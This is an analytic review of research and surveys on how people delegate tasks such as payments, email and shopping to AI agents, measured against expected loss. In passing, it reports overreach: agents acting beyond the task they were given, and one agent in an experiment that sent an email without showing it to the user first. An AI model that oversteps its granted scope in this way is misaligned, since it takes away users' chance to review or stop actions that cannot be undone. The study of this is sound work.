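# Do people's delegation choices to AI agents track expected loss?

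## Expected loss as a measure of good delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, running code or making a payment. Each time people use one, they decide how much to leave to it, including whether it may spend money without asking, read medical records or delete files. Many people have firm views about where the limits lie. Judging whether those limits, and the choices people go on to make, fit the risks requires a measure. Engineers and economists often use expected loss, which is the probability of each possible failure multiplied by the harm it would cause, added up over all possible failures.

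Expected loss matters more for delegation to agents than for the use of chat assistants, because an agent's mistakes take effect outside the conversation. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, give the example of fixing a software bug. A chat assistant suggests a fix that the user can look over first, while an agent changes the code itself, tests it and saves the new version to the project from the user's own account, and the user has few chances to check its work along the way. An agent that misreads a request can open files the user never meant to expose, use up a paid allowance or permanently delete work, whereas a chat assistant that misreads one gives the user a poor answer.

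### Handing over, granting access, approving

Delegation means letting an agent do a task, which involves several decisions. Ma and colleagues describe a user who hands over a task, decides how much autonomy to grant, and rejoins the work at the points where they kept a say. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero at Google DeepMind, adds that delegating transfers authority and responsibility along with the work. When measuring delegation, it helps to separate handing over the task, granting access, and approving or watching the agent's actions, because the same person can be more cautious about one than another.

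When someone hands an agent the task of paying the household bills, the agent's error rate matters in place of their own. They also give the agent access to the inbox where the bills arrive and some power over the bank account. This access limits the possible loss, since an agent that can read a bank statement but cannot move money cannot lose the rent. Access also tends to outlast the task, and it determines how far the agent can overreach, that is, act beyond the task it was given. People may not know how much access they have granted. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that lay users often cannot tell from the technical names of an agent's tools whether a tool spends, publishes, deletes or reads something private.

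An approval prompt is the agent's request for permission to take one action. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without such prompts. A standing rule is a limit a person sets in advance for a whole kind of action, such as "never spend money". In the system Yan studied, users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. A user who chooses "ask" decides nothing in advance, because every action the rule covers still triggers a prompt. In some products, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. An instruction typed to the agent, such as "check with me first", is not strictly a standing rule unless the software enforces it.

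Access and approval settings together determine an agent's autonomy, which is how much it may do before a person must agree or can step in. Even when the settings stay the same, a person's oversight can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without looking for evidence against it, or approval fatigue, the decline in attention to approval prompts as they are repeated. A person may therefore approve every payment, as the settings require, without reading any of the prompts. Usage logs, the records a product automatically collects of what users and agents did, show that the person clicked but not whether they read the prompt.

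### The expected cost of a way of working

The expected cost of doing a task in a given way is

p(1 − d)S + c

where p is the chance of an error, d is the share of errors that someone catches in time, S is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c is the cost of time and checking. The first part of the sum is the expected loss. The second is what a person pays whether or not anything goes wrong.

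Stakes are the size of the loss if an error is neither caught nor repaired, while S is the loss that remains after any repair. The difference between them depends on reversibility, which is how far one can undo an action. Suppose $2,000 goes to the wrong account and the bank gets it back within a week for a $30 fee. The stakes were $2,000, but S was $30 and some worry. Tomašev and colleagues list executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. Stakes and reversibility can vary separately. For an experiment with students, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor*, designed one task in which an agent compared three internship offers and another in which it emailed a professor. They classed both as moderate in stakes, although a student can ignore a bad recommendation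 but cannot recall a sent email.

The cost of using an agent has to be compared with the cost of doing the task oneself, because people also make mistakes, such as mistyping account numbers, and their time is worth something. The figures below are invented. They assume that checking the agent's work takes 50 cents' worth of attention and catches 90% of errors, and that the error rates for doing the task oneself already account for a normal second look.

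| Task | Doing it oneself | Agent, unchecked | Agent, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of $2,000 | 0.5% × $2,000 + $5 of time = $15 | 1% × $2,000 = $20 | 1% × 10% × $2,000 + $0.50 = $2.50 |
| Groceries, where a mistake costs $5 | 2% × $5 + $5 of time = $5.10 | 5% × $5 = $0.25 | 5% × 10% × $5 + $0.50 = about $0.53 |

For the transfer, the agent errs twice as often as the person. Using it unchecked is the worst of the three options, and using it with a check is the best by a wide margin. Checking the grocery order wastes money because the check costs 50 cents and prevents less than 23 cents of expected loss. Someone who checks every grocery order and no transfers is therefore checking the wrong task, even if the total amount of checking looks responsible.

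The result for the transfer depends heavily on d. If automation bias makes the person catch only half of the errors, the checked transfer costs $10.50. If the person catches none, it costs $20.50, which is more than an unchecked transfer.

### Where the theory comes from

In 1999, Horvitz applied this arithmetic in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* to LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then chose whichever of acting, asking or doing nothing had the highest expected utility. The expected utility of acting is the value of acting when the user wants help, multiplied by the probability that they do, plus the value of acting when the user doesn't want help, multiplied by the probability that they don't. The expected utilities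 of asking and doing nothing have the same form.

In a made-up example on Horvitz's utility scale from zero to one, acting scores 1 if the user wanted the appointment and 0 if not. Doing nothing scores 0.2 if the user wanted it and 1 if not. Asking scores 0.8 if the user wanted it and 0.6 if not, since a question is a small nuisance either way. Doing nothing is then best when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 40%, asking is best between 40% and 75%, and acting is best above that. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the system should be surer before it acts.

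Horvitz had the software make this choice, but users of present-day agents make much of it themselves in the settings. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, and Horvitz observed that thresholds set this way imply an expected-utility model. By the same reasoning, a user's standing rule is evidence of how likely and how harmful they think an error would be. Horvitz's model also included uncertainty about whether the user wanted the action at all, which is a reason to count overreach as an error. For example, p should include the chance that an agent books a flight when its user only asked for prices, even if it books the right one.

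Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. It requires the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for both the person and the machine, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Few people who set up an agent could supply even half of these values. A single p also does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. An agent that handles invoices can pay a fraudulent one or refuse a genuine one, and these mistakes have different costs. A user who has noticed only the refusals will have a poor idea of the expected loss.

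*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) treats how much to automate as a separate question for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each can be automated to a low or a high level. The bill-paying agent might collect invoices and compare them with past ones on its own, propose which to pay, and send no money until the user approves. A remark such as "I don't trust agents with my finances" is therefore hard to score, because it could refer to any of the four functions, and the expected loss from reading a bank statement is much lower than the expected loss from wiring money.

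Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a version of this model in which expected loss is the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure causes harm at the chosen level of automation, times the severity of the harm. The second term corresponds to 1 − d. They then add the costs of automation and human oversight and look for the level of automation that minimizes the total. Under their assumptions, that level falls when failures become more likely or more severe, and when oversight becomes cheaper.

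Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate, p, is independent of the level of automation. This assumption fits agents badly, because an agent with wider access and a longer run of unsupervised steps has more ways to fail, so p probably rises with autonomy. Their main example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. From that loss, an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million and an assumed 90% chance that a failure would turn into harm, they infer that the deployment was about 98% likely to fail. One loss cannot support that inference, since a failure with a 2% chance could have caused the same loss. An incident can be good evidence about S, but estimating p also requires knowing how often the same kind of deployment was tried and went well.

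### What tracking would look like in data

Usually nobody can compute the right level of autonomy for a person and compare it with the level they chose, because S is partly private. Only the patient can say how much it would hurt to have a therapist's notes leak, and a large enough S makes almost any refusal rational. An outside observer who calls somebody too cautious is often just assuming a smaller S. The pattern of choices across tasks is easier to test than the level, because even a person with unusual values should respond in predictable directions when the risks change. If people's choices track expected loss, the data would show three signs of it.

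As expected loss rises, people should give an agent less freedom to act alone, but they may still hand over as many tasks. In the invented example, the agent handles both the transfer and the groceries, but only the transfer is checked. A survey that asks whether people would "use an agent for" banking doesn't measure how much freedom they would give it.

Delegation need not fall smoothly as expected loss rises. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and verify the result. For any given amount of verification, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is nearly always none or all of it. A tiny difference in the worker's skill at spotting errors can then change which way of working is best. A sensible person's delegation might therefore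 drop in sudden steps, while the average over many people would fall gradually because their steps come at different points.

Choices should also respond to each of p, d and S. A person who restricts the agent whenever the sum of money is large, regardless of how well it handles payments, is tracking only stakes. That works reasonably well when error rates are similar everywhere, but badly when they vary. Because the terms in the formula multiply, doubling the stakes should affect choices a great deal when the agent often errs and hardly at all when it almost never does. It should also matter less when a mistake would be obvious at once. Testing these predictions requires a study that varies the three terms separately. Comparisons between domains such as health and shopping change all three together, along with many other factors.

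The last mark of good delegation is that choices take account of the benefit. Two tasks can have the same expected loss while one saves three hours and the other saves a minute, and the agent should get more room in the first. Calibrated delegation means granting more autonomy the lower the expected loss is relative to the benefit. A small benefit can rule out delegation even when there is almost no risk. Tomašev and colleagues note that negotiating, specifying and verifying also take effort, so below some level of complexity it is simpler to do the task directly. People may refuse to delegate just because explaining the job takes longer than doing it, and researchers who ask only about trust will mistake this for fear.

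All three marks depend on whose loss one counts. Huang and colleagues show that a worker can delegate too much from the employer's point of view without any bias or misjudgement. In their example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12 and bears 30% of the worker's cost of effort. Suppose the worker cannot spot any of the AI's errors and has an effort cost of 3 for doing the task by hand. Working by hand is then worth 1.5 to the worker and unchecked delegation 3.1, so the worker delegates, and the employer's value drops from 6.6 to 4.9. The worker would look careless in a log, but is exactly tracking the part of the expected loss that falls on the worker. The same problem arises at home whenever an agent can harm someone other than its user, for example by embarrassing a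 friend or leaking a relative's address.

### High stakes and flat bans

A large possible loss is not enough to make delegation a mistake. Expected loss depends on the stakes multiplied by the error rate that remains after checking, whether a person or an agent does the task, so higher stakes strengthen the case for whichever method leaves fewer errors. In the invented transfer, the remaining error rate is 0.5% by hand and 0.1% with a checked agent. If the sum rises to $20,000, the expected cost is $105 by hand and $20.50 with the checked agent, and the advantage of delegating grows from $12.50 to $84.50.

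An unchecked agent leaves more errors than the person does, 1% against 0.5%, but saves $5 of time, so the two break even at a transfer of $1,000. Below that amount, it is reasonable to let the agent pay unchecked. Above it, the person should either check the agent's work or make the transfer by hand. However, good checking may cost more when a lot is at stake. Tomašev and colleagues expect that for some high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring will be expensive enough to make a human cheaper. In those cases, the argument against the agent depends on c and could change if checking became easier.

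Refusing to delegate a whole domain, such as anything involving money, can be a sensible shortcut when p is unknown, even though a flat ban appears to fail the tests above because it ignores differences in p, d and S within the domain. If the agent's error rate on transfers could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, an unchecked transfer has an expected cost of between $2 and $100. Doing it by hand costs $15, so a ban gives up at most $13 per transfer and may save as much as $85. A person who thought the two extremes equally likely would expect an unchecked transfer to cost $51, and would do better to keep the task.

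Uncertainty about the error rate does not by itself justify a ban on transfers. Expected cost is linear in the error rate p, so someone who cares only about average cost needs only their average estimate of p. If that estimate were 0.4%, an unchecked transfer would have an expected cost of $8 and the ban would be a mistake, however uncertain the estimate. If checking catches 90% of errors, a checked transfer has an expected cost of $10.50 even at a 5% error rate, which is still less than doing it by hand. A ban makes most sense when the person also doubts their ability to catch mistakes, or when judging each case would take more effort than it saves. Doubts about accuracy cannot justify a ban for groceries, because even an agent that got every order wrong would cost $5.00 per order, ten cents less than doing the shopping oneself.

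Risk aversion is another reason to support bans. Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution, calls the product of probability and consequences a simple but insufficient definition of risk, because a risk-averse person puts more weight on the extremes than an average does. A $2,000 loss that only annoys one household can make another miss a rent payment. Giving S a larger value for the poorer household accounts for this without changing the formula, but then the dollar amount of the transfer no longer measures S.

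*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) considers an AI system whose accuracy varies sharply between tasks that look alike. If users knew the error on each task, they would do best to delegate whenever it was below a fixed threshold. Because they don't know it, and one bad failure can outweigh many small gains, cautious users in the model compare the threshold with a pessimistic upper estimate of the error instead of their average guess. They therefore refuse to delegate unfamiliar tasks even when the agent would probably do them well, which looks from the outside like a flat ban. As they see more of the agent's work, however, their pessimistic estimate should fall, and they should start to delegate some of these tasks. A permanent ban cuts off much of that evidence, so one sign that a ban rests on uncertainty about the error is that the user relaxes it after seeing the agent do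 well with small sums or on drafts it doesn't send.

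## Surveys of what people say they would let an agent do

In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, but What AI Should Do* (2019), an early account of delegation to AI, Lubars and Tan proposed that motivation, difficulty, risk and trust together determine which tasks people are willing to hand over. These factors correspond loosely to the terms of an expected-loss calculation. Risk includes the harm an error would do, while difficulty and trust affect how likely an error seems. Motivation affects the benefit of delegating, because someone who loves cooking gives up some enjoyment when an agent plans the meals, even if it plans them well. If people's stated limits track expected loss, risk should matter most where trust is low.

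### Forty-five everyday tasks

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites this framework and measures similar factors in one questionnaire. Between April and July 2026, the university researchers surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI, recruiting them through personal networks and the survey platform Prolific. The survey covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from every area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do, supposing it "could do this task for you completely", on a scale from none (0) to the entire amount (4).

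| Area of life | Average amount wanted (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Personal finance ranks in the middle partly because people disagree about it. They wanted no AI at all in 18.7% of finance ratings, second only to mental health at 31.8%, and wanted the AI to do everything in 17.0%, the third-highest share of any area.

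Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor relates to the amount people wanted, holding the other factors, the area of life and people's backgrounds fixed. Each coefficient below is the change on the 0–4 scale associated with a one-point change on a five-point scale, except for prior use, which is a yes-or-no answer.

| Factor | Coefficient | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent to complete the task | 0.473 | Yes |
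| Wanting the AI to lead in a human-AI team | 0.200 | Yes |
| Having used AI for the task before | 0.164 | Yes |
| Expected savings | 0.074 | Yes |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.077 | Yes |
| Privacy concern | 0.003 | No |
| Effect of the task on one's own well-being or identity | 0.012 | No |
| Effect of the task on people one cares about | −0.019 | No |

Of these, trust is the closest to a belief about the error rate, savings are a benefit, and the last two rows are the closest to stakes. If the results are taken at face value, people want more automation when they expect the agent to succeed and save them money, but they don't want less when more depends on the task.

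The stakes result doesn't directly test whether delegation tracks expected loss. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much a task's results affect a person's life, not how much damage a mistake would do, and an important task also offers more to gain from doing it well. They also tested each factor's separate contribution, but not whether stakes matter more when trust is low, as they would if delegation tracked expected loss.

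The privacy result has a similar weakness. Privacy concern was highest for mental health and personal finance, at 3.32 out of 5 for both, and lowest for learning, at 2.34. The model holds the area fixed, so the coefficient doesn't reflect those differences. The coefficient of 0.003 means that privacy concern adds almost nothing once trust and the other variables are also held fixed. Privacy concern may still have lowered trust, since people who fear that an agent will leak their records may trust it less.

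It is also unclear whether prior use made people more willing to delegate or willing people tried AI first. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, with 61.9% holding a positive view of AI and about 88% calling themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

A larger limitation for measuring delegation is that "how much of the task" people want AI to do doesn't show how much freedom they would give it to act alone. People who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how they would like it to work. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself and 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for themselves. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps authority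 over what matters. The 8.8% is weak support for that conclusion, although many people may want a veto without thinking to write it down.

### Doctors, loans and parole

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 US adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026, using quotas and weights to match the population. It distinguished AI that assists with a decision from AI that makes it. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. More would let it assist (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI should have no part in it.

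These people were judging decisions that institutions make about them, rather than tasks they hand over themselves. A rejected applicant bears the loss from a bad hiring decision while the employer keeps most of the savings from automating it, so expected loss would predict a stricter limit. The Rutgers team also found reason to doubt that people know the error rates. Among daily users of AI, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, but on average they judged only 49% of 12 statements about AI correctly, about the same as the public as a whole.

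*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the academic studies, analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. The Ithra cultural centre in Saudi Arabia collected the answers for its digital well-being programme in July and August 2023, before agents were in common use. Respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements. On average across countries, 45.3% agreed with "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor", and 49.8% would let an AI teach their child. Agreement was 60.6% for using a service such as a chatbot to "talk through a minor mental health challenge", and 75.7% for an AI companion that helps with day-to-day tasks.

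Mental health ranks above medicine in this study but well below it in the US survey of 45 tasks. The two surveys differ in date, country and sample, and also in the stakes their wording describes. Ithra's statement described a conversation about a minor problem, while Wheeler and colleagues' tasks included support during emotional distress. The statement about the doctor involved a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. The reversal suggests that people do not simply react to the words "mental health".

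Yankouskaya and colleagues also found that a single general willingness to delegate accounted well for the answers on all four roles. Someone who would accept an AI doctor was likely to accept an AI teacher too, although the possible losses have little in common. Trust in online information was the strongest predictor. The predicted share accepting an AI doctor was 30.4% at one standard deviation below average trust and 54.5% at one above. The paper describes the direction of its trust scale inconsistently, so this finding holds only if the analysis scored the scale in the right direction. Women were less willing than men in every role, and countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points after adjusting for personal characteristics. Some of that gap could be sensible, because an AI doctor is a better choice where the alternative is no doctor.

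### Money and confidential data

The best independent evidence on financial tasks comes from Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). For the survey, NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 4,073 US adults from a panel of randomly selected households in September and October 2025. NORC asked how comfortable they would be with an agent doing each of five financial tasks on their behalf "without needing your approval each time". Between 56% and 74% were uncomfortable, depending on the task. Only 1% said they had ever used such a service, and most of those described ordinary automatic transfers or fraud alerts.

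People were much more specific when Consumer Reports asked which safeguards would make them more comfortable. Of those asked, 45% chose being able to approve each action, 44% full reimbursement for the agent's mistakes, 43% being able to undo actions easily, and 39% knowing that someone had tested the agent for accuracy. Approval raises the chance of catching an error, reimbursement and undoing reduce the resulting loss, and testing bears on how likely an error is. Large minorities therefore recognise each part of expected loss when it is listed for them. Another 25% said that nothing would make them comfortable. We cannot tell from answers to a hypothetical list whether good experience with an agent would soften what looks like an outright refusal.

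Companies with a commercial interest ran most of the other surveys. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, November 2026) reports an online survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested. When asked what confidential data they would share with an agent, 38% said their location and 34% their calendar, but only 15% said their financial information, and 32% would share nothing. SEON benefits when businesses see agents as a fraud problem, but its results are consistent with those of Consumer Reports.

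*Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (Forestell, 2026), by Visa's chief product and strategy officer, reports a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 US consumers from May 2026. Only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% did when Visa secured the transaction. Visa has a commercial interest in this result, and its announcement does not include the question's wording. Respondents may have reasoned that a card network would refund a bad payment, which lowers the loss, or they may just have recognised a familiar name.

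The consultancy Accenture, which advises companies on selling through agents, ran the biggest of these surveys. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, surveyed online in January 2026. Of these, 74% would have an agent carry out specific instructions, such as reordering a product or organising a return, 32% would let it choose a purchase within limits such as a budget if they could approve it before payment, and only 9% would let it start and complete purchases by itself within set limits. Accenture's headline figure is far more favourable to agents, with 74% saying they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them.

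### How the wording changes the answer

The friend comparison and the 9% come from the same survey, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap. Ranking an agent above a friend is weak evidence of what a person would let either one do. In surveys about shopping and payments, the share of people who would let an agent act varies widely with the question.

PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, reports people's interest in agents in *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey by the payments company Ecommpay of 1,750 people in five European countries. The table lists their results with the others.

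| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Would have an agent carry out specific instructions | 74% | Wright and colleagues |
| Interested in delegating grocery shopping | 69% | PYMNTS |
| Comfortable with routine purchases without approving each one | 24% | Consumer Reports |
| Trust generative AI to handle payments | 23% | Forestell |
| Want an agent to complete purchases with their approval | 13.9% | Salivio |
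| Would let an agent buy by itself within set limits | 9% | Wright and colleagues |

Some of this spread is reasonable. Interest mostly reflects the benefit of delegating, discomfort reflects the possible loss, and trust reflects the chance of an error. Permission requires weighing all three, so it comes closest to a delegation decision. Someone can be interested in an agent that buys groceries, feel uneasy about it, and still allow it with a spending cap.

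Other differences between the survey results are harder to justify. The share of Europeans who wanted an agent to complete purchases with their approval was smaller than the share of Americans who were comfortable with an agent making routine purchases without it. Approval should make delegation safer, so the difference probably arises because one survey asked what people want and the other what they are comfortable with, or because the two populations differ. Answers to questions about trust also vary by age. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 US adults, about 20% of Generation Z but 12% of Baby Boomers trusted AI to place an order for them.

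Answers about health also differ between surveys. In the PYMNTS survey, 71% of respondents were interested in using agents to manage health and wellness, but people wanted AI to do the whole task in only 10.4% of the physical-health ratings that Wheeler and colleagues collected. "Health and wellness" can mean a workout plan or a change of medication, so each respondent decides how much is at stake.

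In surveys, more people accept an agent applying for credit when they approve the application first. PYMNTS's *79% of Consumers Want AI Credit Agents to Explain Themselves* (2026) reports that 63% of US consumers would let an agent compare credit offers and 49% would let it apply. The 49% assumed that they would approve the application first, according to PYMNTS's *Giving AI Credit*, which carries the logo of the payments company Thredd. When Consumer Reports asked about an agent applying without approval whenever it decided that the person might need more credit, about 15% were comfortable. The surveys also used different samples, and PYMNTS asked about permission while Consumer Reports asked about comfort, so approval can't explain the whole gap.

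### Amounts, domains and expected loss

Most surveys cover a $5 purchase and a $5,000 one with the same question, so they cannot show directly whether people's limits depend on the amount. The next best evidence comes from comparing different uses of money within one survey. The figures below combine respondents who told Consumer Reports they were somewhat or very uncomfortable.

| What the agent would do without approval each time | Uncomfortable |
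|---|---|
| Switch to cheaper insurance or credit | 56% |
| Move money between the person's own accounts to avoid fees | 57% |
| Buy and sell investments | 62% |
| Buy routine products or services | 64% |
| Apply for a loan or credit card | 74% |

These shares differ more than they would if people reacted only to the word "money", but they do not follow the likely size of the loss either. Slightly more people were uncomfortable with an agent buying detergent than with one making trades, although an unwanted pack of detergent costs a few dollars and can often be returned, while a bad trade can cost thousands. The two tasks that caused the least discomfort were the only ones described as offering a saving. In the task that caused the most, the agent decides that the person might want to borrow. The benefit to the person and the risk of the agent overreaching fit this order better than the amount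 at stake does.

Accenture's results by type of purchase show a similar pattern. The share of respondents who would let an agent buy by itself ranged only from 7.0% for travel to 12.5% for insurance, telecoms and utilities, with snacks, takeaways and alcohol at 8.2%. An insurance policy is a bigger commitment than a takeaway, but choosing one is also more of a chore. Wright and colleagues argue that people hand over choices that feel like a hassle and keep those that are personally meaningful.

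If delegation tracked expected loss, people would also pull back further from full autonomy when a purchase is riskier. For groceries and household supplies, 8.6% would let an agent buy alone and 74.4% would have it carry out instructions, a ratio of 12%. The ratio is also 12% for beauty, fashion and electronics (8.1% against 70.1%), although a laptop costs far more than detergent. It is 10% for travel and 16% for insurance and other recurring services, so people are again most willing to delegate in a category that involves a large commitment. Their answers vary far more with how much the agent may do alone than with what it buys.

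The area of life a task belongs to also explains little about how much automation people wanted. The percentages that Wheeler and colleagues published imply that differences between the nine areas account for only about 4% of the variation. The rest is variation between people and between tasks in the same area. Those tasks can have very different stakes. "Physical health", for example, covers both planning a workout and interpreting symptoms. Renewing subscriptions is the only "personal finance" task that involves spending, while booking flights and hotels counts as travel. Wheeler and colleagues did not compare individual tasks, because each received fewer than 60 ratings on average and they had not chosen the tasks to vary the stakes.

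PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase. Survey questions rarely name a sum, but this one names only one, so we can't tell whether the share would rise with the price.

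## Experiments on how stakes and reversibility affect delegation

Survey respondents have to imagine the agent, the task and what could go wrong. An experiment can give everyone the same agent and change only the task, which makes it easier to tell whether people want more control because more is at stake or because they couldn't undo a mistake.

### Five tasks with one agent

At Virginia Tech, Pochampally and colleagues watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well, but none had used a comparable agent. After each of five tasks, they answered several questions on a 1-to-5 scale, including how much they trusted the agent, wanted it to ask before acting, and wanted to check the result by hand.

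| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval | Wish to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check that a graded assignment is ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

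Participants wanted approval more strongly for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the AI less with the email than with every other task except the schedule, where the difference was not statistically significant. How much they wanted to check results hardly varied between tasks, and the differences could be due to chance.

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected to this in their written comments, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user understands what the agent did and thinks it did the job well, but wishes it had asked. Eight students had a milder version of this reaction in the scheduling task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

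Regretting a good result can be consistent with expected loss, because a gamble that paid off may still have been a bad gamble. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the email contained something the student would have cut, and the student would value that loss at $40. Sending the email unseen then has an expected loss of $2. A preview that takes 50 cents' worth of attention and catches 90% of such slips reduces the total to 70 cents. One student, who had told the agent to send the email, still wanted to review it because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context", which is a worry about error if error includes doing something the user didn't want.

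Pochampally and colleagues put more weight on authority, and argue that people want the last word on such actions however competent the agent is. As an agent builds a long record of good emails, someone who cares about expected loss should eventually stop wanting the preview, while someone who cares about authority should keep wanting it. Each student sent only one email, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

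### Irreversibility against stakes

Pochampally and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the email and the assignment that irreversibility and visibility to other people matter more than stakes alone. However, the agent in the assignment task only named the file it took to be the final version and looked for missing materials. The student would still have had to submit the file, and could have caught a mistake first. In the formula p(1 − d)S, the loss S was large for the assignment, but the share of errors caught, d, could be close to one. For the email, d was zero because nobody saw the text before it went out. Expected loss may therefore predict the low concern about the assignment.

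The study's classification adds to the confusion by listing both tasks as irreversible. Submitting the wrong file may be irreversible, but the agent didn't submit anything.

Two other pairs of tasks allow cleaner comparisons. The email and the internship offers had the same stated stakes, but only the email involved an action outside the student's computer. The wish for approval was 4.65 for the email and 2.50 for the internship offers, which supports the idea that people respond to whether they can still step in. The deadline search and the assignment check both ended in a report to the student, but a mistake about the assignment would be much more serious. If students tracked expected loss, they should have wanted to check the assignment more carefully, but their ratings were 3.35 for the assignment and 3.45 for the deadline. In their comments, however, students said they would double-check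 the assignment because the consequences of being wrong were too serious. With 20 people and one question per topic, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in the ratings.

The email task also differed from the others in other ways. Students rated it the least successful, so some of the lost trust may have come from a belief that the agent made more errors on it. It always came second, after a harmless file search, so it was every student's first experience of the agent acting on the outside world. After seeing the agent act without approval, students rated how much they wanted it to ask first, a question that means little for a task in which the agent only gives advice. Students might have felt no regret at all if OpenClaw had shown drafts by default.

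The experiment also had no real stakes, because the email went to a test account and the assignment was made up. Pochampally and colleagues expect real stakes to strengthen the objections to the email. But real grades might also have raised concern about the assignment, which would weaken their conclusion about stakes. They acknowledge that a proper test would vary reversibility and visibility separately while holding stakes constant.

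### Perceived risk and trust in everyday tasks

A larger experiment used more consequential tasks, though only in simulation. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. They randomly assigned participants to edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither. They chose three higher-risk and three lower-risk tasks based on a pilot study in which nine people rated how risky it felt to rely on the agent for each task.

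The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor correct its execution. Its third column, calculated from the published calibration scores, gives the share who trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

| Task | Risk in pilot | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars | High | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a $12,000 credit card debt | High | 79% | 78% |
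| Book a television repair | High | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Low | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Low | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | 81% | 6% |

Trust in the plan averaged 86% for the higher-risk tasks and 87% for the lower-risk ones, and it bore little relation to how often the agent succeeded. Nearly nine in ten people trusted the plan for the currency trades, although it always led the agent to miss one trade. Watching the agent carry out the plan made people more sceptical, but 52% still wrongly trusted the result.

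Across all participants and tasks, He and colleagues found that people who saw more risk trusted the agent less. The correlation was −0.29 for trust in the plan and −0.16 for trust in the execution. Since average trust was almost the same for the two groups of tasks, these correlations probably reflect differences between people in how risky they found the same task. People who saw more risk were no better at judging whether the agent had succeeded, as the correlation between perceived risk and correct trust in the execution was 0.000. For the plan, the correlation was slightly negative, which is hard to interpret because all three higher-risk tasks came with flawed plans.

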